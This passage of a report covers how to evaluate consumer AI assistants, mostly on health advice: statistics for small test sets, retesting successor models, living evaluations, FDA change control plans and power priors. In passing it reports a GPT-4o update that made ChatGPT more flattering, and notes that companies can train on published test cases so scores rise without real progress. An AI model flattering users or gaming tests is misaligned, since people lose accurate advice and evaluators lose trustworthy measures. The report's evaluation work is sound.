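If an assistant fails one of 60 cases instead of none, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 5% to nearly 8%. Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of users. Mount Sinai cites OpenAI's figure that about 40 million people use ChatGPT Health each day. If one in 10,000 of them had an emergency on a given day, there would be 4,000 emergencies, and an assistant that missed 1% of them would miss 40.

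The formula assumes independent cases, and 16 variants of one vignette are far from independent. One reviewer of the triage study pointed out that most variations barely affected the answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the assistant 960 times. A standard correction is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants per vignette and r is the similarity of their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For the 64 emergency responses, r works out at about 0.62, which leaves an effective number of about six. With half of six answers wrong, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The estimate of r is itself rough because it rests on four vignettes, but the 51.6% is clearly much less precise than 64 responses suggest.

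The absence of failures on textbook emergencies has the same weakness as evidence. If all 128 responses were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate for similar emergencies would be about 2%. If the variants of each vignette always received the same answer, there would be only eight independent results, and the upper limit would be 31%. Writing new cases is therefore better than writing new variants of old ones.

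Comparing two models also takes many cases. If each model gets different cases, a team needs about 200 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, but only about 36 per model for a fall from 50% to 20%. Giving both models the same cases usually reduces these numbers, because the team can ignore the cases on which the models agree. In the replication, the letter-only format and the original format gave different results on 45 of 720 pairs of answers, with 32 in favour of the letter-only format and 13 against. Pairing the answers made it possible to detect this difference of 2.6 points, which would probably have been missed with two separate sets of 720 answers.

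### How a retest goes wrong

| Problem | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has trained on the published cases, or the company has patched them | much more improvement on old cases than on fresh ones | add fresh cases of the same kind |
| A different judge model scores the answers | the old answers get new scores | rescore old and new answers with the same judge, and have people check a sample |
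| The old snapshot is gone | the old name no longer works, or leads to answers unlike the stored ones | rerun another model from the original study and treat the comparison as approximate |
| A ceiling effect | both models get nearly everything right | add harder cases or use a finer scale |

Ramaswamy and colleagues published their prompts and the assistant's answers, which made the replication possible. Publication also gave companies more than nine months to train on the prompts or correct the specific failures before December 2026. Testers can check for this by giving fresh cases to both the old model and its successor. Suppose the old model fails 50% of the published cases and 48% of the fresh ones, while its successor fails 10% and 35%. The improvement is 40 points on the published cases but only 13 on the fresh ones. The 13 points are the better estimate of progress, and the other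 27 probably come from training on the published cases or fixing those specific failures. A team that retests at every release needs new cases each time, because companies can train on cases once they are public.

New cases have to be as difficult as the old ones. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, the models recognised ketoacidosis in all 75 exam-format trials, but the new patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, while the original patient had much milder symptoms. Even careful rewriting can change a case. A doctor who checked the 60 rewritten vignettes in the second experiment found that the urgency or content had changed in eight, and the researchers replaced them.

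The choice of judge can affect results more than the choice of model. Six models gave free-text answers to the original ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. One judge classified one of the six answers as advice to go to the emergency department immediately, and the other classified five that way. A team that switched judges between an old and a new test could mistake the difference between judges for a large change in safety. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which compares two triage tools for patients, concludes that scoring by language models can help with screening but needs validation against clinicians' judgements.

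If the old snapshot is gone, rescoring its stored answers can show whether the scoring has changed, but not how the old model would have handled new cases or wording. Even an API version of GPT-5 mini would be only a partial substitute for ChatGPT Health.

Ceiling effects can come from the scoring as well as from easy cases. In the triage study, the scoring accepted either C or D for 24 of the 60 vignettes, and ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of its responses to these, which leaves a successor little room to improve. An assistant that always answered C would have passed all 24, and 38 of the 60 vignettes overall (63%), but would have sent none of the four unambiguous emergencies to hospital in time.

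## Evaluations that are kept up to date

A bridge test can show whether an old finding holds for one successor, but not whether it will hold for the next release. In a living evaluation, researchers repeat the test on a schedule or at each release, and keep the method and the earlier results. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers have tried for more than ten years to keep evidence reviews current, with mixed success.

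### How quickly medical reviews go out of date

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria, such as every trial of a drug for preventing strokes, and usually combines their results. New trials can make its conclusion wrong. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for new evidence important enough to require an update. Evidence counted if it caused a main outcome or a result on deaths to gain or lose statistical significance, changed the size of either effect by at least half, or provided important new information about harm.

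They found such a signal for 57 of the reviews, and the median time to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). For 23% of the reviews the signal came within two years of publication, for 15% within one year, and for 7% by the day of publication. Slow publication accounts for some of these early signals, since only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search.

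Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed that reviewers search for new studies continuously and update an online review whenever they find something relevant. In reviews on 28 neurotrauma topics, they had found that the median time from a study's publication to its appearance in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. *Living systematic review* (2017) recommends the method for fields where research appears rapidly, the evidence is uncertain and new results could change decisions. Research on assistants nearly always meets the first two conditions. The third is a good reason against keeping every test up to date, since few decisions depend on results such as a trivia score.

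At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would change the free ChatGPT model more than 30 times in 5.5 years. In Iacono's audit, 35 of 40 records appeared when a successor to at least one tested model was already available, whereas 7% of medical reviews were out of date at publication. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a successor is only a reason to suspect that a conclusion has changed, while Shojania and colleagues counted actual changes in the evidence. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for assistants, which would mean retesting 100 published findings on each successive model and recording when each conclusion changed.

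Medicine also has an advantage that no schedule can supply, because a drug stays the same. Each new trial adds to the old ones and makes the combined estimate more precise. When a company replaces a model, the old results describe a different product, so the researchers have to keep the rounds of evaluation separate and work out how they relate to each other.

### When to start a new round

The date of a review's latest version is a better guide to how current it is than the label "living". Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, published 25 living reviews on COVID-19. According to *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, the review authors never updated 13 of them, updated eight once and updated four more than once. In June 2023, readers could still identify 20 of the 25 as living. Nineteen reviews had described what would trigger an update, and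 at least seven of those were never updated, though in some cases the trigger may never have occurred.

Evaluators could retest an assistant on fixed dates, after each release or after some other change to the product. Testing on fixed dates is easy to plan but misses short-lived versions. The first version of GPT-6 Luna was the free ChatGPT model from 7 to 29 October 2026, so a team that tested on the first of every month would have missed it. A team that tested after each release would have included it, but could still miss an unannounced change to the system instruction. Outsiders may notice such a change only if they happen to be testing at the time.

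A team can deal with both problems by running a small check often and the full test only when the check gives a reason to. Some living reviews already work like this. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane team that searched for new studies every month but published only three full updates in two years. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, a plan for a review of a group of drugs, schedules a check every three months, with an update only if the new information is likely to make a substantial difference, for example to the direction or size of an effect. A team tracking an assistant could ask 60 questions a month and run all 1,000 when the answers shift, when the default model changes, and at least once a year.

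Frequent checks produce false alarms, and Elliott and colleagues warn about the same problem in reviews whose authors repeat their statistical tests at every update. If each of k independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which comes to 46% for 12 monthly checks. Lowering the chance to 0.4% per check brings the yearly figure back to about 5%, but the team will then miss more of the real changes. How strict to be depends on what follows from an alarm. If it only starts a full round, a false one wastes some work. If the team announces that the assistant has become less safe, it needs much stronger evidence.

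### Why some questions have to stay the same

Companies can train on published questions, so a team that keeps using the same ones may end up measuring memorization. But if the team replaces all the questions when the model changes, it can't tell whether the new model or the new questions changed the score. In the invented example below, the two rounds have 200 questions each and share 50 of them.

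| Questions | Old assistant, March | New assistant, September |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared questions | 15 wrong (30%) | 10 wrong (20%) |
| 150 questions used in one round only | 45 wrong (30%) | 50 wrong (33%) |
| All 200 | 60 wrong (30%) | 60 wrong (30%) |

The error rate on the shared questions fell by 10 percentage points, although the overall rate stayed at 30%. The new assistant did worse on the new questions than on the shared ones, so the new questions were probably harder. If its 10-point advantage applies to them too, the old assistant would have got about 43% of them wrong. Without the shared questions, the team couldn't have told whether the assistant had improved while the questions got harder, or neither had changed. NewsGuard's audits have this weakness because they use new false claims in every round.

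Fifty shared questions are too few in practice, because a difference of five errors could easily be due to chance. A difference of 20 errors on 200 questions probably wouldn't be.

The shared questions can leak as well, even if the team never publishes them, because the company receives them each time someone puts them to its assistant. One precaution is to replace them gradually, so that each question stays for only a few rounds. Neighbouring rounds then always have questions in common, but distant rounds are connected only through the rounds between them, and the errors add up. If the comparison between neighbouring rounds has a margin of error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the margin after k steps is

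5 × √k

or 15 points after nine steps. The team could say quite precisely whether the assistant had improved since the last round but only vaguely how it compared with the one from nine rounds ago.

The team can also link the rounds by testing the same model in each one. A model with public weights is a good choice because no company can withdraw or change it. If its error rate rises from 40% in one round to 50% in the next, the questions have become harder, at least for that model. Questions about recent events, for example, get harder every year for a model whose training ended in 2024, but not for an assistant that searches the web. It therefore seems safest to use both shared questions and a fixed model, and to look for an explanation if their results differ.

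### Grading, old results and when to stop

A new judge can make an unchanged assistant look better or worse, as the two judges in the triage replication did. A team that replaces its judge model therefore has to regrade the earlier answers, which it can do only if it kept them along with the scores. It also needs to store the exact prompts, settings and date of each run.

Elliott and colleagues suggest citing a living review by its version number or date, so later readers can tell which version supported a claim. They also match the amount of checking to the size of the change. If a new search finds nothing, only the search date changes. If new studies make almost no difference, an editor's check may be enough. If the conclusion changes, the update goes through rapid but full peer review. Matching the checking to the change would suit evaluations of assistants too, since most rounds will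 probably confirm the last one and outside reviewers have little time.

It is best to decide in advance when to stop updating. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a team that planned to end its review once the estimates were stable and unlikely to change, or once the question no longer mattered. The medical journal BMJ sets a two-year limit, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue. Only six of Cochrane's 25 COVID-19 reviews gave criteria for ending continual updates.

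A team has a better reason to stop testing when every assistant gets nearly everything right, or when no plausible result would change what anyone does. Stable results are a weaker reason, because three rounds with little change are weak evidence about the next release. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, made ChatGPT much more flattering. A team that stops should put the date of the last round at the top of the page, because people may go on citing the results for years.

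### What running evaluations can say about net value

Benchmarks that add new questions are the easiest to maintain. LiveBench, which began in 2024, takes questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and grades answers against known solutions instead of using a judge model. *LiveMedBench* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, using software to turn online discussions into clinical cases. New cases make it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. The software grades answers against a list of criteria for each case, and the paper reports that this method is in line with doctors' judgements.

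Such a benchmark can help estimate how often an assistant gives good or bad medical advice, which affects both b and h in the formula for net value. It doesn't measure what people do with the advice. In the Oxford trial, participants using the models did far worse than the models alone at naming a relevant condition, so even an up-to-date score for the models would be a poor guide to how well their users do.

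Recurring audits of consumer assistants test something closer to what people use. NewsGuard ran a round in January 2026 and published another edition in May. Its figures cover only one kind of harm, repeating false claims in the news, and leave out the benefit of other answers. Full Fact's daily test used the same questions throughout, so companies could have corrected those particular answers. The EBU's test of news answers was much larger than either, but it needed 271 journalists, which may be why no new round has followed.

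The International AI Safety Report summarises other people's research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it creates. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They also issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a year was too long to wait. The report can alert readers to new kinds of harm, but it doesn't estimate how much an ordinary user gains from an assistant or what that user would have done without one.

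Researchers can also keep a catalogue of studies current, as the EPPI Centre at University College London does with its living map of studies that evaluate language models in health and social care. According to its *About this map* (2026), version 11 came out on 30 June 2026 and contains 996 reports, 54 of them new. The centre has published a version about every two months, so two more would have been due by the start of December at that pace. The project has no fixed end date, according to the centre's *Generative LLM-Based Tools for Health and Social Care Applications*. The four versions up to June came out 67 to 114 days after the last search for each, while Elliott and colleagues put the usual delay for a systematic review at more than a year.

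The map is also a good example of changing a method openly. From version 4, the team used generative AI to help classify the studies. It then dropped one category, the type of health service, because the automatic classification was unreliable. Each record shows whether people classified it alone or with help from AI, so users can check whether an apparent trend began with the new method.

The map does not record which model was tested in studies that are only about answering patients' questions, so someone judging a consumer assistant cannot filter them by model. The EPPI Centre puts these studies in a separate section of 2,104 reports, together with studies of medical education and exam questions, and classifies them only by application, type of article and map version. The studies were so numerous, and many of them small and similar, that classifying them fully would have taken time from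 studies the centre considered more important for policy.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues offer a way to keep a map of the evidence current that takes less work. They published the code for their audit of medical papers, so anyone can repeat the search and recalculate every figure. They had good reason to, because reviews in their data covered models 3.51 quarters older than those in the reference group of empirical studies. But the code's table of model releases ends in 2025, so someone who reran it in 2027 without extending the table would find new papers and calculate the lags incorrectly.

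### A rule for changed software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similarly had to decide which software changes to medical devices that contain AI need new evidence. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

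The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things in a plan:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the required test results set in advance
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Suppose a program looks for broken bones in X-rays of adults. It finds 92% of fractures and correctly clears 88% of healthy bones. The plan allows the company to retrain it on new images as long as neither figure drops on a test set that the developers can't see. The company can release a version that scores 94% and 89% to hospitals, but not one that scores 95% and 84%, even though the second finds more fractures. The company needs a new application to offer the program for children, because the plan covers only adults.

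Most consumer assistants aren't sold as medical devices, so these rules don't apply to them. An independent evaluator could still borrow the approach and write down, before the next release, what evidence each kind of change would call for:

| Change to the assistant | New evidence |
|---|---|
| Layout of the app | none |
| New snapshot under the same name | a short check, and a full round if the result crosses a limit set in advance |
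| New default model | a full round with shared and fresh questions |
| New search, memory or system instruction | a full round in the app itself |
| Advertising, or an opening to younger users | a new test, because the old one didn't cover this use |

The main benefit is that nobody can choose the test after seeing the results. If the limit for missed emergencies is 2% and the new model misses 4% of them, the evaluator can't decide afterwards to judge it by average accuracy instead.

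This approach is harder to use for assistants for two reasons. A manufacturer knows when it changes its own software, but an outside evaluator may not know when an assistant has changed. The FDA's plans also cover specific changes to products with a defined use, whereas replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna may have changed the answers to almost any question. If a plan allowed such a replacement after a few tests, most of the new behaviour would go unexamined. Testing everything would take longer than the model stays in the product.

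### Cost, access and known tests

Keeping evidence current takes a lot of work. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* notes that updating a conventional review can take about as much work as starting again. According to *When and how to update systematic reviews*, Cochrane once aimed to keep all its reviews up to date but had to give up that principle because it had more than 6,000 of them. Running an automatic test on a new model takes much less work than updating a review. Expert grading takes the most work, but it also makes the results credible when the subject is health or news.

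Evaluators also need companies to keep the old snapshot available for as long as possible and to tell them when something has changed. But Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, in which the average score on an index of companies' openness about their models fell from 58 to 40. They want funders to pay for API access and to make grants conditional on full reporting of the model and settings. That would help evaluators test models, but not the app that subscribers use.

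New questions don't fully stop companies from preparing for a test. A company that knows the format can train on thousands of similar cases without seeing the real ones. The assistant may then improve at written cases with four possible answers but remain just as bad at noticing that a worried parent has left out the child's age. An occasional unannounced task in another format would help reveal this, but the task would have to be new each time because companies could prepare for one they had already seen.

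Even an up-to-date test of an assistant's answers leaves out the people who read them, and research that includes people is scarce. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 84 randomised trials, but they didn't require the trials to use real patient data, and their search ended nine months later, in June 2026. In their data, only 0.71% of papers on safety guardrails had a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

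### A trial with a replaceable model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose trials in which the model is a replaceable component. Such a trial would keep recruiting people and randomly assign them to use either an assistant or whatever they would otherwise use. When the company replaced the model, new participants would get the new one, while the tasks, outcomes and recruitment rules would stay the same. Medical researchers already run "platform trials", which add and drop treatments under a common protocol.

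Suppose such a trial measured how often 1,200 people chose the right level of medical care while the assistant went through three versions. Half of the participants in each version's period used the assistant.

| Version | Participants | Right choice with assistant | Right choice without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 41% | 45% | −4 points |
| 2 | 300 | 49% | 47% | +2 points |
| 3 | 300 | 60% | 52% | +8 points |

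The pooled result is the average of the differences, weighted by the number of participants:

0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = +0.5 points

If the differences are real, a headline that the assistant "made no difference" would be wrong about versions 1 and 3. The 0.5 points are the average effect of giving people whichever version was current during the trial. This average could help a health service decide whether to recommend a product that the company will keep changing, provided later versions resemble the earlier ones. Someone who wants to know about the current assistant needs the result for version 3.

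That result is much less certain. With 150 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for version 3 is about 11 points, so its true effect could be slightly negative. The pooled result has a margin of under 6 points. Researchers can compromise by moving each version's estimate part of the way towards the average, and further for versions with few participants. How far to move the estimates depends on how much the versions really differ, which is hard to estimate from only three.

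The trial has to keep recruiting a group without the assistant throughout, because the assistant's net value depends on the alternative people have now, and that changes too. In the example, people without the assistant improved from 45% to 52%, perhaps because ordinary web search got better. If the researchers had stopped recruiting that group after the first period to save money, they would have compared 60% with 45% and credited version 3 with 15 points instead of 8.

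The trial would be most useful for prediction if the differences stayed similar across several versions while the models became much more capable. The obstacle would then probably be how people use the assistant, and readers could expect the next version to have much the same effect. If the differences varied widely between versions, readers would have reason to wait for new results after every release.

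The researchers would also need a change control plan of their own. Participants agree to use a particular kind of product, and a new version may add advertising or a memory of earlier chats, or have weaker safeguards. The protocol would have to specify which versions can enter the trial after a short safety check and which need the ethics committee's approval first. If that approval took three months, a version as short-lived as the first GPT-6 Luna would be gone before any participant had used it.

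## Combining old and new evidence into a judgement of net value

Readers will often have an old study with human users, a newer test that only graded answers, and a company's announcement that it has fixed the problem. Few will have a trial that follows one assistant through three versions. This mixed evidence can still support a judgement if the reader keeps track of which product each source describes.

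### The steps

1. Name the assistant, the users and the alternative. "ChatGPT" is too vague, because free and paying users have different models. "Free ChatGPT in December 2026, for UK adults with new symptoms who would otherwise search the web" is precise enough.
2. List the benefits and harms of each kind of use, including any that nobody has measured.
3. Beside each estimate, write its model age and its likely cause: missing knowledge, training, product design, user behaviour or the test itself.
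4. Decide how much weight the old data keep, preferably before looking at the new results.
5. Put the estimates into the net value formula, then repeat the calculation with higher and lower weights. If the verdict changes, look for the evidence that would settle it.

For the UK adults in the first step, part of the list might look like this:

| Old finding | Tested model | Likely cause | Weights to try |
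|---|---|---|---|
| People in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition less often with an assistant than without one | GPT-4o and two others, 2024 | mostly how people describe symptoms and choose among suggestions | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| ChatGPT Health gave asthma attacks too low an urgency | GPT-5 mini, January 2026 | training, and the format of the test | 0 to 0.3 |
| The free model did about as well as OpenAI's best models on the company's health tests | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | knowledge and training, but free users now have the cheaper Luna | 0.1 to 0.5 |

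The weights are rough guesses, and nobody has tested how well such guesses predict retest results. Model age also counts only the time up to publication. GPT-4o was 637 days old when the Oxford paper appeared in February, and it is 936 days old today.

### Counting old data in part

A statistical method called the power prior shows what a weight does to an estimate. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the new data arrive, and then updates it with those data. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, build the prior from an earlier, similar study. They take the likelihood of the old data, meaning how probable those data would be under each possible value, and raise it to a power w between 0 and 1:

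prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ʷ × initial prior

An old case counts as much as a new one when w = 1 and not at all when w = 0. The method is now common, and *The power prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists clinical trials, genetics, engineering and economics among its uses.

When the data are simple counts, raising the likelihood to the power w is the same as multiplying the old cases by w. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older model misled its users in 20 of 100 cases and its successor misled them in 3 of 60. A weight of 0.2 turns the old study into 4 errors in 20 cases. A flat initial prior, which treats every error rate as equally plausible, adds one error in two cases. The estimated error rate is then

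(1 + 20w + 3) / (2 + 100w + 60)

Suppose also that 30% of uses bring a gain of 1 unit over the alternative, and that each error costs 4 units:

net value per use = 0.3 × 1 − 4 × error rate

The assistant breaks even at an error rate of 7.5%. The last two columns show what happens if the team tests 600 new cases instead of 60 and finds 30 errors, the same 5% rate as in the smaller test.

| Weight of the old data | Error rate, 60 new cases | Net value per use | Error rate, 600 new cases | Net value per use |
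|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | −0.29 | 7.3% | +0.01 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | −0.09 | 5.6% | +0.07 |
| 0 | 6.5% | +0.04 | 5.1% | +0.09 |

With 60 new cases, estimated net value is positive only if w, the weight given to each old case, is below about 0.05, so that the 100 old cases count as no more than five new ones. Publishing the verdict without the weight would hide the most important assumption. With 600 new cases, estimated net value is positive at every weight, although at a weight of 1 there is still about a 40% chance that the true error rate is above break-even.

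Ibrahim and Chen show the same effect in real data. They combined a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 183 patients with an older trial in 823. When the older trial had an average weight of 0.02, the drug appeared to lower the odds of death or disease progression by about 11%, but the data were also compatible with a large increase. At an average weight of 0.53, the estimated reduction was about 30%, and the 95% interval just excluded no effect. The intervals at the three weights in between included no effect. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several weights, both small and large, rather than relying on one.

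### Choosing the weight

The weight is a judgement about how similar the old and new situations are. In the AIDS example, the drug was the same in both trials but the patients differed. With assistants, the product has changed, often in ways the company hasn't described, so there is less reason to start with a weight near 1.

According to *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024), analysts often fix the weight given to older results from earlier knowledge or estimate it from the data, but they can also treat it as unknown and give it a prior of its own. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) uses the estimated weight to measure how well the old and new results agree, from near 0 when they conflict to near 1 when they are compatible.

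One small retest can't settle how much weight to give the old data. In the invented example, the chance of seeing exactly 3 errors in 60 new cases is 0.3% if the old data have a weight of 1, 1.4% with a weight of 0.2 and 1.6% with a weight of 0. The result is good evidence against counting the old cases in full, but it barely distinguishes 0.2 from 0, and those two weights lead to opposite verdicts.

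Iacono objects to the whole idea of asking how much to discount an old result, and would ask which part of the conclusion depends on being close to the current system. The objection is a good one, but the power prior can accommodate it, because different parts of a finding can have different weights. An assistant misleads a user when it gives a wrong answer and the user fails to notice:

error rate = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users miss

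Suppose the older model gave 40 wrong answers in 100 cases and users missed 20 of them, while the successor gave 6 in 60 and users missed 3. The totals are the same as before, but the share of answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that users miss probably go out of date at different speeds. If users' behaviour hasn't changed, the team can pool all the old and new data on it, which gives a miss rate of 50%. The team can then measure the share of wrong answers by grading the successor's answers, without recruiting anyone. If 60 of 600 new answers are wrong, the estimated share is between 10.1% (with a weight of 0 for the old model) and 14.4% (with a weight of 1). The overall error rate is then between 5.1% and 7.2%, which is below break-even whatever the weight.

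Testing the answers alone has thus shown that net value is positive, assuming people still miss half of the errors. If they have come to trust the assistant and now miss three quarters, the error rate is at least 7.6% and net value is slightly negative. The team would therefore do better to spend its remaining money on a small study of whether users check answers than on testing another 600 questions.

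### Benefits go out of date too

An old study's measurements of benefit are as dated as its measurements of harm, though people who dismiss such a study usually have the harms in mind. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks. On a coding benchmark, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. Such company comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model, but they make it likely that a study of GPT-4o understates what a current assistant can do for someone.

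In the example above, 30% of uses brought a gain. If the successor helps in 40% of uses, the break-even error rate rises to 10%. With 60 new cases and a weight of 0.2, net value then rises from −0.09 to +0.01 with no change in the actual error rate.

An old study can also understate harm. It can't include mistakes made with features that didn't exist yet, such as a memory of earlier chats or access to someone's email. People may also rely on a better assistant for more serious matters, which makes each remaining error more harmful. If an error does 6 units of harm instead of 4, net value in the most favourable cell of the table falls from +0.09 to −0.01. A reader who gives old harms a low weight therefore has to ask whether the old benefits, and the old estimate of harm per error, should get a low weight too.

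### Who has to prove what

People disagree about whether to believe an old finding that nobody has retested. In terms of the power prior, some want to give it a weight near 0 until someone shows that the flaw it reported is still there, while others want a weight near 1 until someone shows that the flaw is gone.

The first side worries about misinformation. Axios warned in February 2026 that researchers who can't keep up with AI may themselves misinform people. Its examples were the Oxford trial and a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The Brown-led study prompted models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, and many of the models were outdated. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life" because a better system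 may appear a week after publication.

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably believes it. Nobody has lied, but both the study's conclusion and the headline omit the model and its settings. The error can also favour AI, as when a school buys tutoring software because "AI shows promise in tutoring".

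They also counted how many papers could mislead in this way. Of 8,921 papers, mainly in medicine, law, education and science, 8.9% had all three of these problems:

- the best model tested was at least 12 ECI points behind the best available
- the authors left out an important setting
- the authors drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with anything else

If either a general conclusion or a missing comparison counts as the third problem, the share rises to 36.8%. So a minority of papers have the worst combination of problems, and nobody knows how many of those reached a wrong conclusion.

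The other side worries about accountability. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on the development of AI systems are "internal to the firms themselves". She said this leaves the people who study or regulate the companies, or seek redress from them, with far less power. Finlayson said that AI companies benefit from academic research without doing it, and spend their time on models that respond to the problems others have observed. So an outside team can spend a year finding a flaw, and the company can cite its newest model as a reason to ignore the result.

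Neither of them says outright that companies should bear the burden of proof, but the argument for it is easy to complete. If every finding stopped counting at the next release, most of the studies in Iacono's sample would have been at least partly obsolete before anyone could read them. A company could then escape criticism by releasing models often, even if the new ones were no better.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we ask about older and current models separately. Iacono points out that a dated result remains evidence about the system the researchers tested. Axios mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to several suicides. Whether an older version harmed those people doesn't depend on how the current one behaves, so a new release can weaken only the prediction that the same thing will happen again.

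What remains is how to advise people before a retest. Suppose q is the probability that the flaw is still there, L is the harm a warning prevents if it is, and B is the benefit people lose by heeding the warning if it isn't. The warning is worth keeping if

q × L > (1 − q) × B, or q > B / (B + L)

If the harm from a mistake (L) is 9 and the benefit lost by keeping an unnecessary warning (B) is 1, the warning should stay until the probability that the flaw remains falls below 10%. If the harm is no greater than the lost benefit, the warning should go once the flaw is more likely gone than not. An old finding about missed emergencies should therefore stand longer than an old finding about film trivia, even if both come from the same model.

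It also seems fair to ask more of the company than of outsiders, because the company can run the old test on the new model before release. But it can't be expected to answer a claim without knowing what the researchers tested, so researchers who want their findings to last have a duty to name the version and settings.

An older model's errors may also have causes other than its age. In January 2026, hours after US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Wired called this expected behaviour because the model's training data ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, checked this explanation. If it were right, the answers would have been consistently out of date, but they weren't. A newer model might not have fixed the problem, since a chatbot that can search the web may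 still answer without searching.

### What a claimed fix has to show

Companies often respond to a finding by announcing that they have dealt with it. A claim of this kind is strong enough to bring the weight of the old data close to zero if it meets four conditions:

- **The same test.** The old and new versions get the same tasks, settings and scoring, and the company publishes both failure rates, not just the relative improvement.
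- **Fresh cases.** The improvement also appears on cases that the company couldn't have trained on or patched individually.
- **A named version.** The claim gives the snapshot, or at least the product, plan and date.
- **Independent measurement.** Someone outside the company chooses the cases and scores the answers, or repeats enough of the test to check the company's figures.

It is hard to meet all four at once. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a team that asked ChatGPT, ten times each, whether research had supported more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% when the team repeated the experiment in 2025. This is an independent comparison on the same task, but the improvement is only 3.5 points. If the two rounds used separate samples of 700 hypotheses, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points.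 If they used the same hypotheses, the comparison would be more precise, but ChatGPT could have seen more of the papers in training by the second round.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) got fresh test cases by writing 2,100 questions from BBC stories published the same day. They put these to six named models between 9 and 22 February, so no company could have trained on the answers. A single two-week round can't show whether any faults have been fixed, but a team could repeat the method after a new model is released. Including one unchanged model in both rounds would show whether the questions had become easier.

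The results also give reason for caution about accepting a fix tested on only one question format. According to Stanford HAI, many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, and these high scores hid their trouble with slightly wrong premises. Real users often get a detail wrong when they ask, so a company that fixed the errors on well-formed questions could truthfully report success while many of its users noticed little difference.

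A fix can also have side effects, so a claim that a flaw is fixed should cover the opposite error, such as sending people to hospital needlessly. A later update can also undo the fix. James Zou, who co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4's changing behaviour, told Fortune (2023) that it was "extremely important" to monitor models continuously. Evidence of a fix, like evidence of the original flaw, comes from the version tested, so it should also count for less after the next release.

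Most announcements meet only one or two of the conditions, but they still provide some evidence. For example, OpenAI used the same standard to assess replies to people in distress before and after a dated update, but it set that standard itself. Given such evidence, a reader might reasonably lower the weight of older findings from 0.5 to 0.2 and see whether the verdict changes.

### Deciding before the evidence is current

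People can't put off every decision until someone has tested the latest version. The health economist Martin Buxton described this problem in a 1987 chapter on evaluating heart transplants in the UK. Buxton's law, as quoted in *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), is that a rigorous evaluation always seems premature until "it is suddenly too late".

An early evaluation has little data and may describe a version that nobody will use. *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a surgical device whose new version replaces the old one, complicating every earlier comparison with medical treatment. A late evaluation may come after everyone has made up their minds. According to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* of surgical trials, this happened with keyhole surgery to remove the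 gallbladder. Surgeons adopted it quickly and haphazardly, and most were convinced of its worth by the time of the randomised trials. Evaluations of AI assistants are already late in one respect, because METR found that many programmers would no longer work without AI, even for a trial.

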